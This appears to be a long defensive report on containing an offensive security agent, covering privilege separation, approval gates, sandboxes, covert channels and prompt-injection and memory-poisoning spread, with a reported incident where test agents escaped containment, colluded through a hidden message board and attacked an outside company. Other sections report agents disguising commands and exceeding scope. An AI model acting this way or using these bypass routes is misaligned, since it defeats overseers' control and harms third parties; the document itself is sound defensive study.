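Splitting the tools between two agents gave much more protection than structuring the output. A malicious email cannot make the agent that reads it use a tool that agent does not have. Structured output protects less because an instruction can still fit in the description field. In the scenario where attackers tried to steal budget figures, 28.3% of attacks succeeded against one agent with structured output, and none succeeded against either two-agent version.

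The first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao chose attacks that had already succeeded against the single agent. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 might have failed on a second attempt. In the full two-agent arrangement, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, but the actor did not act on it. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written specifically to survive the summary, which could do better.

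Cheng and Tsao conclude that the agent that reads untrusted content should not also hold the dangerous tools. The attacker agent cannot follow this rule because it must read the target's replies and use a shell to respond. But the company can apply the rule to the system as a whole by giving the deployment agent, which holds the release key, only a tested patch and the number of a confirmed finding.

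### Checking each action before it runs

Some tools are too broad for an operator to grant or withhold as a whole. The attacker agent needs its shell, but the company would want to permit some commands and forbid others. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), independent researcher Qishuai Jing tested a design that checks each action separately. Jing assumed that the agent was the adversary or that an attacker had taken control of it.

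In this design, a planner proposes an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the records. The idea comes from separation of duties, an old accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation.

At the booking company, the attacker agent might have written a script to request other guests' invoices from the staging copy. With this design, the script would run only after the following steps:

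1. The attacker agent submits a request in a fixed format that gives the type of operation, the script's location and the target. The gate does not have to interpret a shell command, which the agent could disguise in many ways.
2. The gate checks the request against written rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". The staging copy is on the company's list of targets, so the answer is "allow". A request to attack the payment provider would get "deny". If the answer were "ask", a person would have to approve the request before a deadline, and silence would count as a refusal.
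3. The gate records a digest of the script with the approval. A digest is a short code calculated from the exact bytes of a file, so even a small edit changes it.
4. The executor calculates the digest again. If the agent has changed the script since the gate approved it, the two digests differ and the executor refuses to run it.
5. The executor runs the script and marks the approval as used. The agent cannot use it again.
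6. The auditor checks the records on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing gave steps 4 and 5 their present form after tests exposed weaknesses in earlier versions. One version checked the request but not the file, so an agent could get approval for one script and then substitute another. In a test of seven such substitutions, two deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it. Another version accepted approvals that an agent had already used, so each approval now works only once.

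The full benchmark had 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. The main success rates cover the 117 disguised actions that could run. With no protection, 98.3% of them succeeded. A gate that read only the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full four-role design reduced it to 30.8%. Adding an operating-system sandbox cut it to 7.7%. The sandbox caught actions that the gate missed, such as attempts to reach a protected folder by another name.

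The 7.7% is an estimate from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing tested attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) took effect. The rates are close, but the model had not predicted any of those five. In one, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted area because the sandbox protected only one of the computer's drives from deletion. The experiment used a single Windows machine and did not test agents working together to bypass the gate.

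The protected system also blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, a false denial rate of 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because it allowed the agent to write in fewer places than the gate's rules did. Better coordination between the two might prevent some of these false denials.

Jing also tried instructing models to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised actions, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures count a request for confirmation as letting the action through, because an unattended agent might approve its own request. They overstate the danger when a person answers the requests.

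The gate can also lose records when many agents use it at once. Jing's first version lost 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to the log together, and 31.32% with eight. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The digest proves that the executor ran the approved script, but not that the script was harmless. An exploit might download more code while it runs or take control of the staging server. The server would then use its own authority to act for the attacker agent, and its actions would not pass through the gate. This is a version of the confused deputy problem. The company therefore has to restrict the staging server as strictly as the agent. The server should hold no production passwords and have no connection to the real payment provider.

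The gate also needs the terms of each test. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI reviewers were given only a general policy and not the user's request, they missed nearly all the out-of-scope actions by penetration-testing agents. At the booking company, a person should enter the permitted targets in the gate's rules before each test, and the attacker agent should have no way to edit them.

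### Permissions that expire

An agent may keep access to something long after it stops needing it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) describes a system called PORTICO that withdraws such access when the reason for it ends. A written contract for each task states what a coding agent can use from the start, what it can request later and what is always forbidden. When PORTICO grants a request, it issues a handle, a reference that works only for a particular resource and action during that part of the task.

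In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file only, so it requests the second, receives a handle to it and makes the edit. PORTICO cancels the handle once the relevant tests pass. PORTICO runs the tests itself, so the agent cannot extend its access by claiming that it still has work to do.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions. Both completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to use its old permission, PORTICO refused every time and the other system allowed it every time. The results were the same in six further cases, where the agent tried to use an expired permission to change a file. These results follow almost inevitably from PORTICO's rules, so they mainly show that the software works as intended.

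PORTICO's effect on ordinary work is more informative. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra access, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. The fixed list was less strict, however, and the agent went outside the task's scope in about 8% of runs, compared with none under PORTICO. When the researcher removed the option to request more access, the success rate fell to 21%. A contract can also end a permission too early and leave the agent unable to finish.

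The company could give the attacker agent a handle to a hotel manager's test account while the agent checks whether managers can see each other's invoices, then cancel the handle after the check. Cancelling the handle does not erase what the agent has read, so if the agent had seen the account's password, it might be able to log in by another route until someone changed the password. It is safer for a separate program to hold the password and log in for the agent. This does not cover passwords the agent finds for itself, as Wiz's Red Agent does, because the system never issued them and has no handle to cancel.

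*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds such limits into a programming language. A compiler checks each piece of code an agent writes before any of it runs. The code can open a file or use the network only if the surrounding program has given it a permission token, an unforgeable value that authorises the action. The compiler also rejects code that tries to keep the token after the permission should have ended. These rules apply even if the model is hostile.

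Zhao and colleagues identify two ways around the checks. Code can look up other parts of the program by name while it runs, or it can start a separate process outside the language. They recommend using a safe mode that forbids both. But the attacker agent has to run scanners and exploits as separate processes, so the company would have to allow at least some of these processes and contain them with other controls.

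### Human approval

CaMeL and Jing's gate both refer some decisions to a person. Willison warned in 2023 that people who receive too many of these requests will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic later reported that users approved about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, which originally asked before it changed files, ran commands or used the network.

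That figure does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic also reports that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. It responded by adding a sandbox where the agent could work freely on the project's files but had no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, but Anthropic does not report whether people judged the remaining ones more carefully.

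A model can also review the requests. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model approves or blocks commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using this mode inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Approval also offers little protection when someone has deceived the person giving it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

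The request did not look suspicious because it came from the user. The dual-model pattern and CaMeL would also have trusted it for that reason, although a strict CaMeL policy on outgoing data might have stopped the last step. Anthropic concluded that the only effective defenses in such cases are limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection and keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them.

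The attacker agent may run thousands of commands in a single test, so the booking company cannot usefully ask a person to approve each one. It would do better to reserve approval for rare decisions with serious consequences, such as adding a new target or releasing a patch. The person approving a patch should see the changed code and independent test results, because a summary based on the attacker agent's report would let that agent influence the decision.

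### When the agent looks for a way round

Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. The table shows which parts of each design would still work if the agent behaved this way.

| Design | What still holds | What the agent could exploit |
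|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The quarantined model has no tools | The privileged model can choose a harmful action, and the pattern has no check on its choices |
| CaMeL | The interpreter applies its data policies to every step | The planner can write a harmful plan that the policies allow |
| Separate tools | The reader cannot use the actor's tools | The reader can write a false summary that leads the actor to do harm |
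| Four roles | Every request must pass the gate, and altered scripts do not run | The rules may allow a harmful action, or a compromised server may act without a request |
| Expiring permissions | Old handles no longer work | The agent may remember or discover a password |
| Human approval | A person can refuse | The agent can present a harmful action as routine |

CaMeL is the least suited of these designs to containing the attacker agent. Its main guarantee is that outsiders cannot change the plan, which helps little if the agent that writes the plan is the problem. Jing and Santos-Grueiro both designed for an untrusted planner, so their controls transfer better to the attacker agent.

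Those controls still have to cover every route to the same result. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that the agents' checks were often attached to individual tools. If the file tool refused to change a file, the agent could make the same change through the shell. Subagents also inherited the main agent's permissions. A careful operator would give the attacker agent's subagents only the access they need and enforce file and network limits on the whole process.

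The company could also tell the attacker agent where to stop and rely on it to obey. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 security tasks that an agent could complete only by going outside the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within scope more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 35.6 percentage points, and was also the more capable attacker, by 10 points. A more skilled agent is therefore not necessarily less restrained. But the company cannot depend on an instruction that one model follows so much more often than another, especially if it plans to replace the model every few months.

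The experiments on CaMeL, OpenClaw, the four-role design and PORTICO used email, office, coding and system administration tasks, and did not measure how many flaws an offensive agent would miss under the same restrictions. An 11.1% false denial rate might hinder the attacker agent only a little if the refused actions were routine file changes, but a great deal if they were the unusual commands that exploits often need. The booking company could test this by planting known flaws in its staging copy and comparing how many the agent finds with and without the gate.

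Even well-written rules work only if the agent cannot change them. Jing keeps the gate, its rules and the records where the agent cannot write, and relies on the sandbox to enforce this. Santos-Grueiro likewise assumes that the agent cannot break out of its sandbox.

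## How well sandboxes hold an agent that can find software flaws

A sandbox always shares something with its host, the computer it runs on. The less it shares, the less code the booking company's attacker agent can search for a way out.

### What each type shares with its host

The kernel is usually the most exposed part. Programs use requests called system calls to get files, memory and network connections from it, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a system call can give a program control of the whole computer. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares the main types of sandbox, and the table adds a separate computer to that comparison.

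| Type | What it still shares with the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, which refuses access to anything the operator has not listed | Very little slowdown |
| Container | The kernel, although each container has its own view of files, programs and the network | Little slowdown, but its strength depends on the setup |
| gVisor | gVisor's own code and limited access to the kernel | Some work runs much more slowly |
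| Small purpose-built virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hypervisor and a few imitated devices | More complicated to set up |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and many imitated devices | Slower to start, and needs more memory |
| Separate computer | The network and any service that both computers use | Another machine to buy and maintain |

gVisor is a program that sits between a container and the kernel and answers most system calls itself. An agent would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Calculations run at about normal speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. That could be a serious problem for an attacker agent that restarts its target thousands of times.

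A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates devices such as disks and displays. Firecracker leaves out the devices it does not need, which gives an agent less to attack, and it can start in under 125 milliseconds.

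In an August 2026 test by Trail of Bits, a model with strong hacking skills escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not escape Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, in the time allowed. Schneier cites the test against virtual machines, but the result favours small ones. It was a single test, though, and a stronger model or a longer attempt might have escaped Firecracker too.

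NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel but does not make this mandatory. Its mandatory controls limit network access, file writes outside the agent's workspace and changes to configuration files. NVIDIA wrote the guidance for coding agents that a hostile instruction might mislead. An attacker agent can look for kernel flaws by itself, so the booking company should treat a separate kernel as mandatory too.

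Separating agents from the host does not necessarily separate them from one another. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that red-team agents at OpenAI had found a way to communicate despite being isolated. Running agents on separate computers leaves fewer shared components that they could use to communicate, but does not help if all the computers use the same service.

### What an approved destination lets an agent do

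Operators usually control a sandbox's network access with an allowlist, a list of destinations that programs inside may contact. A proxy blocks all other connections. The booking company might allow only its model provider, a source of software packages and the staging copy.

The leak from Anthropic's Cowork product shows the weakness of this approach, since the files went to an approved destination. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function a program can reach there, which in this case included uploads to any Anthropic account.

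The booking company would have to review its own list in the same way. A package service might accept uploads as well as downloads. The staging copy sends confirmation emails to guests, so if it is connected to a real mail server, an agent that can reach only the staging copy could still send text to an outsider.

Anthropic fixed its leak with a second proxy, which passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The booking company should be careful about copying this arrangement, because an attacker agent that took control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

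A proxy can also fail to verify where a request is going. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's process sandbox relies on the destination name that the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that this may let code reach unlisted hosts. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but is harder to run.

Anthropic concludes that the software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part. In Anthropic's own systems, hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, but a custom proxy failed. That record is encouraging for established sandboxes, but most of it comes from agents doing ordinary work, so it gives less assurance about an agent whose task is to find new flaws.

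### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on a computer for signs of an intrusion. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine, which appeared as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

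Even if the booking company's detection software could see inside the sandbox, ordinary alarms would go off all day because the attacker agent's job is to attempt break-ins. It would be more useful to watch from outside the sandbox for any attempt to contact something other than the approved destinations. A person still has to recognise what such an alarm means, which OpenAI's staff did not do in time.

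### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that two weeks earlier an OpenAI engineer had publicly explained how the company's sandboxes would prevent almost exactly what happened next.

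OpenAI explains in its technical report that each run had its own container and that separate controls limited network access. OpenAI assumed these measures would keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. But the agents could contact Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted so that they could install software packages. Artifactory served many runs at once and could reach the internet, so both separations depended on it, and the agents used it to get past both.

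In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts for METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board on Artifactory, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not have every message, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse transcripts too long for people to read.

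According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
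| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and began repairs |
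| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents found another way onto the internet | The tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

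OpenAI discovered that its agents were connected to the attack 55 days after the agents first reached the internet and nine days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

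The incident supports part of what each side says about sandboxes. Sharing a credential and an internet-connected service among agents that were supposed to be isolated was a familiar mistake. But fixing the known problems was not enough. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found on 5 July, and within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents were using a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. Some also gained control of the virtual machine around their container. This failure was more serious than those in the misconfigured evaluations that OpenAI and others have disclosed, where an agent had internet access from the start.

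After the attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment and required a small virtual machine for every research workload there. It now also requires two independent layers of network controls for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. These changes are a better response to the failure than repairing Artifactory again would have been, but they do not show that the next sandbox will contain an agent.

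Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. They may be right, but the METR investigation did not test this claim. Greenblatt writes that the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigation's scope.

OpenAI also argues that closer monitoring would have helped. Some of its models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can check that text for signs of trouble. OpenAI had not run these checks on the ExploitGym agents. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may do less well against an attack that looks different.

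OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The booking company could adopt the same rule with little disruption, because pausing a test of its staging copy does not interrupt service to hotels.

The company should also let the attacker agent stop without finding anything. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board, and the agents kept trying increasingly risky approaches. A well-written part of the booking software might likewise contain no flaw that the agent can exploit, so the company should accept "nothing found" as a successful result.

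### Claims that containment has worked

CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI on the incident, makes the strongest claim that sandboxes do hold. It writes in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* that none of its offensive agents has escaped its intended sandbox.

CrowdStrike surrounds an agent with four nested barriers: a process sandbox, a container, a virtual machine and an isolated network. Other controls check tool calls and shell commands or cap the agent's time, spending and number of requests. Each control is supposed to work even if another fails. For example, if a new form of a forbidden command got past the command filter, the network would still block any connection it tried to make. A person must approve any system package the agent asks to install, and an unanswered request counts as refused.

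The design is sensible, but CrowdStrike's claim is hard to assess. The company does not say how many tests it ran, how long they lasted or which models it used, and it cites no outside check. It also says that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. A record of no escapes is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it, since OpenAI could have made a similar claim in early May without knowing that it would soon be false.

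CrowdStrike's design does not justify its claim that data theft is impossible at the network layer. Its agents are allowed to contact the model provider, and Anthropic's files left through the same kind of destination. CrowdStrike's proxy adds the company's credentials to outgoing requests, so the agent never holds them. The company does not explain whether the proxy would reject a different key that the agent had obtained elsewhere.

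There is less evidence of how well sandboxes contain Google's CodeMender, which both finds and repairs flaws. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that customers can simulate exploits in either an operating-system sandbox or an isolated virtual machine. People can check the tool's commands and changes to local files.

A virtual machine is a better choice than an operating-system sandbox for exploits that an agent has written itself, because the sandbox normally shares the host's kernel. CodeMender is still in preview, and the announcement gives no results from attempts to escape. An executive at the defence company Thales says an early evaluation showed the potential to cut discovery time by more than 95%, but that figure does not measure containment.

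### Scoring a sandbox

A customer who wants to compare such products could use the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. Its developer, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, gives each of the seven layers a score such as 4.1. The first number is the strength of the limit, from 0 to 4. The second is its granularity, or how precisely an operator can adjust it:

- 0: no control.
- 1: on or off.
- 2: a list of what to allow or block.
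- 3: separate rules for each resource.

The taxonomy also records which systems a product runs on and describes seven threats, including data theft, destructive actions and movement to other machines. The first version covers 26 products, none of which is strong in every layer. georgebuilds therefore recommends combining products and using the stronger score in each layer. One of the examples combines E2B, which runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, with a policy tool called Warden:

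| Layer | E2B | Warden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Resource limits | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Files | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Network | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Credentials | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Control of actions | None | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Logging | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

E2B scores 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because an agent inside it can read any password the operator supplies. georgebuilds warns that the most common setup puts the agent in a strong virtual machine but gives it an open network and real passwords.

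The scheme also has rules for deciding whether a product addresses a threat. TechRadar explains that data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2 for strength. E2B alone fails this test because of its credential score, while the combination passes.

Cowork would probably have passed too, because it sent traffic through a proxy and kept the user's credentials outside its virtual machine, but these measures did not prevent the leak. A strength score describes how hard a limit is for an agent to bypass, not whether the limit already permits the harmful action.

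Combining scores can also overstate how well two products work together. Their rules may conflict, as those of the gate and the sandbox did in Jing's experiment, or together they may leave an opening that neither has alone. The booking company could use the scores to find an obviously missing layer, but it would still have to test the finished system.

### A sandbox for the attacker agent and its staging copy

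The staging copy needs limits as strict as the attacker agent's, so the company could set up the two together:

1. **Separate the test from the rest of the company.** The attacker agent and the staging copy each get a small virtual machine on a computer used only for these tests. If the agent escapes from its virtual machine, it reaches a computer with no production data or passwords.
2. **Replace outside services with imitations.** The staging copy uses a fake payment provider and a mail server that stores messages without sending them. Neither virtual machine needs a route to the internet.
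3. **Install software beforehand.** The company puts the agent's scanners and packages into the virtual machine before the test. If the agent needs another package, a person adds it to the next version. This is slower than a package service, but avoids the kind of connection that failed at OpenAI.
4. **Keep the model connection outside.** A program outside the virtual machine contacts the model provider and passes the agent's commands in. The code inside then has no reason to contact the provider.
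5. **Watch and stop the test from outside.** A firewall on a separate device records every attempted connection. An attempt to contact anything unapproved pauses the test automatically, and the company erases both virtual machines when it ends.

Anthropic had a different reason for moving the equivalent of the program in step 4 outside Cowork's virtual machine. The product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Moving the program can create a new weakness if it can run commands on the host. Anthropic notes that Claude Code has an outer process of this kind, and that a persuasive injected prompt can get it to run something outside the sandbox. The booking company's program should therefore be able to run commands only inside the virtual machine.

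The company should keep its own records outside the sandbox as well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands as different ones in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These cases were small tests and easy to notice, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original transcript store. Even so, the company should not rely on the attacker agent's account of its actions when the firewall can record the agent's connections independently.

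If the company runs several attacker agents at once, it should give each its own staging copy and avoid shared folders, caches and credentials. Otherwise it might recreate OpenAI's message board. OpenAI also recommends continually using red-team agents to check whether important security limits still hold, because ordinary changes can open gaps. The company could do this in a separate test, where an agent is assigned to escape from a spare copy of the environment with nothing valuable within reach.

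These limits would prevent the attacker agent from finding some flaws. It could still discover that guests can read each other's invoices, since that flaw is in the booking software itself. It would miss flaws that appear only when the software connects to the real payment provider, and mistakes in the production network that the staging copy does not reproduce. To test for those, the company would have to open a connection and accept that the agent can use everything it can reach through it.

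## How contamination spreads through messages and shared memory

Even if the sandbox never fails, the attacker agent's findings go to agents that can change and release code. A hidden instruction or false claim in a finding could therefore cause harm in production.

### Noninterference

The strictest form of separation is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. In a mixed-role system, this would mean the restrained agents behave the same way whatever the offensive agent does.

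Let *h* be the full history of inputs and actions in the system, and let purge(*h*) be the same history with the offensive agent's actions removed. The system meets the definition if, for every restrained agent *r* and every possible history *h*:

output(*r*, *h*) = output(*r*, purge(*h*))

Language models choose words partly at random, so a practical test would compare how likely each output is on the two sides.

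The booking company cannot meet this standard and would not want to, because its repair agent needs the attacker agent's reports. For example, the repair agent adds a permission check only when the attacker agent reports that guests can read each other's invoices. If the equation held, the attacker agent's work would have no effect, and the company would have no reason to run that agent.

A more realistic aim is to let the attacker agent influence the others through one narrow channel, and to check what comes through it.

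### How much a report can carry

Engineers measure the capacity of a channel in bits. One bit can distinguish two possibilities, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ. Suppose the company replaces the attacker agent's written report with a form that has three fields:

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| File | 4,096 | 12 |
| Line | 1,024 | 10 |
| Type of flaw | 32 | 5 |
| Whole report | 134,217,728 | 27 |

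If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token in a written report can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A 500-token report can therefore carry up to about 8,300 bits, roughly 300 times the capacity of the form. Ordinary English uses only a small part of this capacity, but a contaminated agent does not have to write that way.

The form's main advantage is that each of its 134 million possible reports describes only a type of flaw and its location, so the attacker agent can't use one to tell the repair agent to skip a test. This holds only if the company's own software supplies the list of files and turns the choices into words. If the attacker agent could create and name a file, it could put an instruction in the name.

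Capacity also adds up over time. If the sender and the receiver have agreed on a code, five reports can carry 135 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The timing and order of the reports can carry a little more, as in the covert channels Lampson described. The company can limit this by capping the number of reports in each test and passing them on at fixed times.

A narrow report can still be false. The attacker agent could name a file that has no flaw and cause the repair agent to rewrite working code. Replaying the exploit would catch this error, but no check on the channel can reveal a flaw that the attacker agent found but did not report.

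### Testing a patch without handing over the exploit

The repair agent needs to check whether its patch stops the attack. Running the exploit would test this, but giving the agent the exploit would undo most of the benefit of the 27-bit form, because an exploit is a program and can contain comments, disguised instructions and code that does something other than the attack.

The company could instead give the exploit to a separate tester, an ordinary program with no language model. The tester would work in its own sandbox:

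1. It starts a fresh staging copy with the patch installed.
2. It runs the exploit against that copy.
3. It checks whether the exploit obtained another guest's invoice.
4. It tells the repair agent "pass" or "fail", which carries one bit.
5. It erases the copy.

An attacker agent could get a bad patch to pass by writing an exploit that stops working after any change to the code. The company therefore needs at least one test that the attacker agent did not write. For the invoice flaw, the tester could log in as one invented guest, request another guest's invoice and check that the system refuses.

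Giving a blue agent only a location and a test result may make its repairs worse. Huang and colleagues credited their blue agent's success to detailed attack reports and did not try this more limited format. The company could add more fixed fields, such as the test account's role and the kind of data it obtained, but each added field lets more information through the channel.

### From the target into the attacker agent

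Contamination can begin before the attacker agent writes anything, because the agent has to read material from its target. An outsider who hides an instruction in an open-source library could affect the booking company in the following way:

1. The attacker agent reads the instruction while studying the library and takes it for a rule of the test.
2. It repeats the rule in the notes attached to its report.
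3. The orchestrator copies those notes into the triage agent's assignment.
4. The triage agent saves the rule in the findings store as advice for later tests.
5. In a later test, the repair agent follows the advice and copies it into documentation for other teams.

The outsider acts only once, before the first step. From then on, the text comes from agents that the company itself runs.

The likelihood of the first step depends heavily on the model and the wording of the hidden instructions. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 181 ordinary tasks that involved emails, web pages, files or bank records containing hidden instructions. On average, 9% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome. When the hidden text presented itself as important, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had no unsafe outcomes, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had them in 39.2% of runs. With a different wording,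 DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 7.2%.

These tests did not include offensive agents, which may be at greater risk. The main tests mixed hostile text with genuine content. When hostile text filled the whole page or message, the unsafe rate for one Qwen model rose from 24.9% to 34.8%. A hostile server likewise controls its entire reply to an offensive agent, and it can try new wording each time the agent sends a request.

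Some agents in the AgentCanary tests avoided harm without showing that they had recognised the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for safe outcomes but below 25 for awareness. An attacker agent that behaved this way might ignore a hostile instruction and still copy it into its report. In Cheng and Tsao's email experiment, injected text reached most of the summaries.

### Through the orchestrator

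An orchestrator can spread contamination by putting material from several agents into the same language model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied this in a simulated kitchen where two robots had to put food in a fridge. In the standard design, one call to GPT-4o-mini received both robots' observations and chose an action for each. The researchers added a false notice to one robot's observations to get the system to break a mug and an egg.

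Bob took at least one harmful action in all five runs when only Alice's observations contained the notice, but Alice took none when only Bob's contained it. The researchers attribute this difference to the order of the text, since Alice came first and the model had already read her notice when it chose Bob's action. When they later repeated the Alice condition, Bob took a harmful action in only three of five runs, so the effect is less reliable than the first result suggests.

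Alice looked almost normal in the first set of runs. She averaged 0.6 harmful actions per run and Bob averaged 2.0, because the model tended to give Bob the destructive work. Anyone who watched only the robots' actions would have suspected Bob, whose own observations were clean.

The researchers then gave each robot a separate model call. Bob took no harmful actions in five runs, although Alice still followed the notice in her own observations. The robots still shared a planner and a memory, and in three of the five runs the planner put harmful subtasks on Bob's list. He ignored them because they conflicted with his stated task.

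A more carefully written notice presented the harmful action as a way to help with Bob's task. It reached the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's reasoning in four, but he acted on it in only one, after finishing his assigned work. Five runs are too few to give a reliable rate, and the experiment used one fairly weak model in one simulated room. It does show that contamination can still spread through shared memory when agents run in separate calls.

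The booking company should avoid having the same model call read the attacker agent's report and write the repair agent's instructions. An ordinary program can fill in those instructions from the fixed fields. The company should also end the repair agent's session as soon as the patch is ready, a precaution that Nagaraja and colleagues suggested but did not test.

### Into memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions so they do not have to relearn everything. Memory poisoning places false or harmful content in those notes, where it can affect a task long after the original source is gone.

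Li and colleagues tested models on 104 AgentCanary tasks in which the memory was already poisoned. In each task, the memory contained a rule linking a plausible phrase to a harmful action, and the user then made an innocent-looking request that used the phrase. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash and averaged 42%.

That average is more than four times the 9% for instructions hidden in outside content. The two sets used different tasks, so the gap does not prove that agents trust memory four times as much. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the results, including its own, but ten of the twelve models had unsafe rates above 35%, which is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

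The tests leave out how the poisoned rule gets into memory. If a hostile page had a 10% chance of getting its rule stored, and a stored rule had a 42% chance of causing harm when somebody triggered it, the whole attack would succeed about 4% of the time. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, warn against confusing the rate of harm from a rule already in memory with the success rate of a complete attack.

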